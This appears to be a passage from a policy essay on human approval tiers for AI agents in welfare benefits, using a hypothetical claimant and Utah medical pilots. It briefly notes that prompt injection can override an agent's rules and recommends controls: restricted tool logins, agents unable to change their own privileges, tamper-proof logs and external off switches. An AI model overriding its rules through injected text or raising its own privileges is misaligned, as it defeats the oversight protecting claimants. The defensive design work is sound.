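A prompt injection may override an instruction such as "never end a benefit without approval". IMDA recommends controlling access to the tool itself. An agent that is only allowed to draft a termination should have a login that can't send one, and a different part of the system should send the notice after an officer approves it. The Australian Signals Directorate says that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when approval is needed, and that agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges. The Government of Canada wants a log the agent can't alter and an off switch outside the agent.

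When no supervisor is available to approve an action, a benefits office should by default keep paying existing claimants until someone can decide. IMDA's advice, which comes from cybersecurity, is to deny the action by default. This is sensible for deleting a database, but denying a renewal would let Rosa's benefit run out.

The Australian Signals Directorate also suggests having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. This may catch random errors, but it offers much less protection against hidden instructions, because attacks that work on one model often work on others. "Named person" in the table therefore means a human.

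### Rosa's claim under the scheme

Rosa uses a chatbot's agent to fill in her application, corrects the phone number it got wrong, and signs. The agency's agent flags her case because she may qualify for food benefits within seven days. At the interview, an eligibility worker asks whether her brother eats with the family and decides whether he belongs to the household. The agency's agent then requests pay stubs and a rent receipt. If nothing arrives in 10 days, a worker phones her.

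Ordinary code calculates $520. In a programme without staffing rules, the agent could approve that amount once independent records had confirmed Rosa's income. But SNAP requires a merit-system employee to certify the claim, so an officer checks the evidence and approves the claim. When Rosa later asks the agency to send notices to her sister's address, the change takes effect only after she answers a text sent to the phone number already on file.

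At renewal, the agent checks her pay against wage records and prepares the case. For SNAP, an officer must again certify it. For Medicaid, the agent could renew her coverage by itself if the data confirmed that she still qualified.

Then the wage match shows her extra income in August. The agent asks her employer for dated pay records, and if July's back pay explains the gap, it closes the case without writing to her. Officers might see the case later in their monthly sample.

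If she still seems to owe $80, an officer looks at the pay stubs, enters her August wages, and only then sees the agent's figure. The officer also decides whether she meant to mislead the agency, without a recommendation from the agent. If her wages are over the limit, an officer checks whether the extra shifts have stopped before ending her benefit. Her payments continue in the meantime.

Apart from the interview, officers would make six decisions about Rosa: who is in her household, her initial claim, her renewal, the debt, her intent and the termination. At 20 minutes each, these would take two hours. If back pay explained the August gap, the last three decisions would be unnecessary and the total would fall to one hour.

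### How an agency could relax a tier

Utah is testing a way to relax human review in medicine. In October 2026 it began a one-year pilot in which Nolla Health's AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. The system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and doesn't handle severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the system prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors check a sample every week.

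This sequence would suit benefit renewals. Officers could first approve every case, then review every case soon after the agent had acted, and finally check only samples. But switching a patient's acne cream is easier than repairing the effects of a missed rent payment. Patients also choose to use Nolla's app, whereas people who need food assistance usually have only one agency to ask.

The sample would also have to be larger. If doctors found no errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. An agency needs about 300 randomly chosen cases without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. If 5% of claimants write in a second language, a random sample would need about 6,000 cases to include 300 of theirs. The agency could review far fewer cases by picking extra ones from that group.

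In another Utah pilot, which renews prescriptions, doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. A benefits agency should likewise earn permission separately for each kind of action, since an agent that handles Medicaid renewals well may be bad at reading self-employment records. In a separate Utah pilot, doctors must agree with more than 98% of the system's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy, so progress depends on results as well as the number of patients.

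Agreement is only a rough measure of accuracy, though. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations, but people who see a recommendation first are more likely to accept it. In a benefits trial, officers should decide each case before they see the agent's answer.

Utah also had a dispute over who should grant permission. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the first prescription-renewal pilot immediately and complained that nobody had consulted it. Utah's AI office can't relax a rule by itself and has to work with the industry's regulator, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. That arrangement still left out many of the doctors who would have spotted medical risks. For benefits, the vendor and the manager who wants a smaller backlog shouldn't decide alone. An outside auditor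 should confirm the results, and claimants' advocates should see them before the agency relaxes any rule.

Better accuracy is a good reason to relax review of a favourable action, such as a renewal that wage records only partly confirm, but not to let an agent judge Rosa's intent. The law may require a person to judge intent, and nobody has a set of correct answers to test the agent against.

Some adverse actions under fixed rules might eventually need less review. The best candidate is Texas's bot, which ends the benefits of people who match a death record perfectly. In the earlier invented example, phoning everyone the bot flagged cost $3,000 for each living person the calls found. A wrongful cutoff is assumed to do the same amount of harm, so the calls would barely be worth making. Very few other reasons for ending a benefit are as clear-cut as a perfect match with a death record.

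### When to tighten it again

An agency should set the limits before it relaxes a tier, while there are no bad results to explain away. Suppose officers check 300 randomly chosen renewals a month and normally find about three errors, a rate of 1%. If the agency tightens review whenever they find eight or more, it will do so in about one month in 100 even if the error rate hasn't changed. If the true rate rises to 3%, they will find eight or more in about two months out of three. Checking fewer renewals would save time but miss more problems.

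Prior review should also resume when the system changes, even if every recent result was good. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes certificates that lapse when an agent's model, tools or surroundings change, with faster renewal for minor updates. HHS recommends checking high-risk systems for bias at least once a year and after any significant change. A new law is an equally good reason to test again, as Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations showed.

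Other warning signs include the same odd wording in unrelated uploads, a jump in missed deadlines, worse results for one group of claimants, and officers who stop catching planted errors. Those officers need smaller queues or better evidence, since sending them more cases when they are already tired would make things worse.

Tightening the approval requirements should take much less evidence than relaxing them. Australia's employment department took about ten months to pause those cancellations. A duty officer should be able to stop an agent's adverse actions the same day. If the doubt is about renewals, existing payments should continue while officers take over the renewals.

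The agency must also correct wrong decisions the agent has already made. When officers find one wrong decision in a sample of 300, they should work out what caused it and check every other file for the same fault. If they correct only the sampled case, perhaps hundreds of other people will be left to discover the mistake themselves.

### Would the scheme slow down help?

For most favourable actions, the scheme should shorten the wait for eligible people, even in offices with a long backlog. Suppose an office receives 400 applications a day and its officers can properly handle 180, so the backlog grows by 220 a day. If an agent can safely approve 240 of the applications from independent records, officers have only 160 left to handle, and the backlog starts to shrink.

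SNAP would gain less, because an employee still has to certify each claim. An agency that cuts its staff as soon as it starts using the agent will lose these gains in every program.

The objection is stronger for people whose circumstances don't appear in any database. Someone who works for cash, has just left an abusive partner or has no fixed address will wait for an officer, while people with complete records get an answer in minutes. Those who wait may need the money most. The agency should put them at the front of officers' queues and, where the law allows, pay a provisional amount. It should also publish their waiting times separately, because a good overall average could hide long waits for this group.

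Refusals of new applications will sometimes take longer too, which can delay appeals. Letting software refuse people instantly would still be a poor solution, because many of them wouldn't appeal at all.

### Would it legitimise automation that shouldn't exist?

Critics of automated welfare might object that a table of safeguards makes it easier for an agency to buy a system it should have rejected. Green found that requirements for human oversight can give this kind of false reassurance. HHS warned states about reviewers becoming a "rubber stamp", and said that human oversight is no substitute for fixing the cause of errors or bias.

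This objection is partly right. The four tiers cannot make an unfair rule fair. Careful officials could have approved every debt under the Dutch all-or-nothing rule and still ruined families.

An agency should therefore have to justify using an agent before it assigns any tiers. It should also ask whether the step is needed. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends considering whether to reduce or eliminate low-value processes instead of giving them to agents. If wage records already confirm Rosa's income, the agency can stop asking for her pay stubs, which removes the risk that she misses the deadline or that the agent misreads her upload.

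Rejecting the scheme wouldn't necessarily keep automation out, though. States are already buying software that flags errors and ranks cases, and most of the worst harms came from systems without such limits. The scheme is useful mainly if it can stop some uses of agents. An agency with too few officers to review adverse actions properly should turn off the agent's ability to draft them until it has hired enough.
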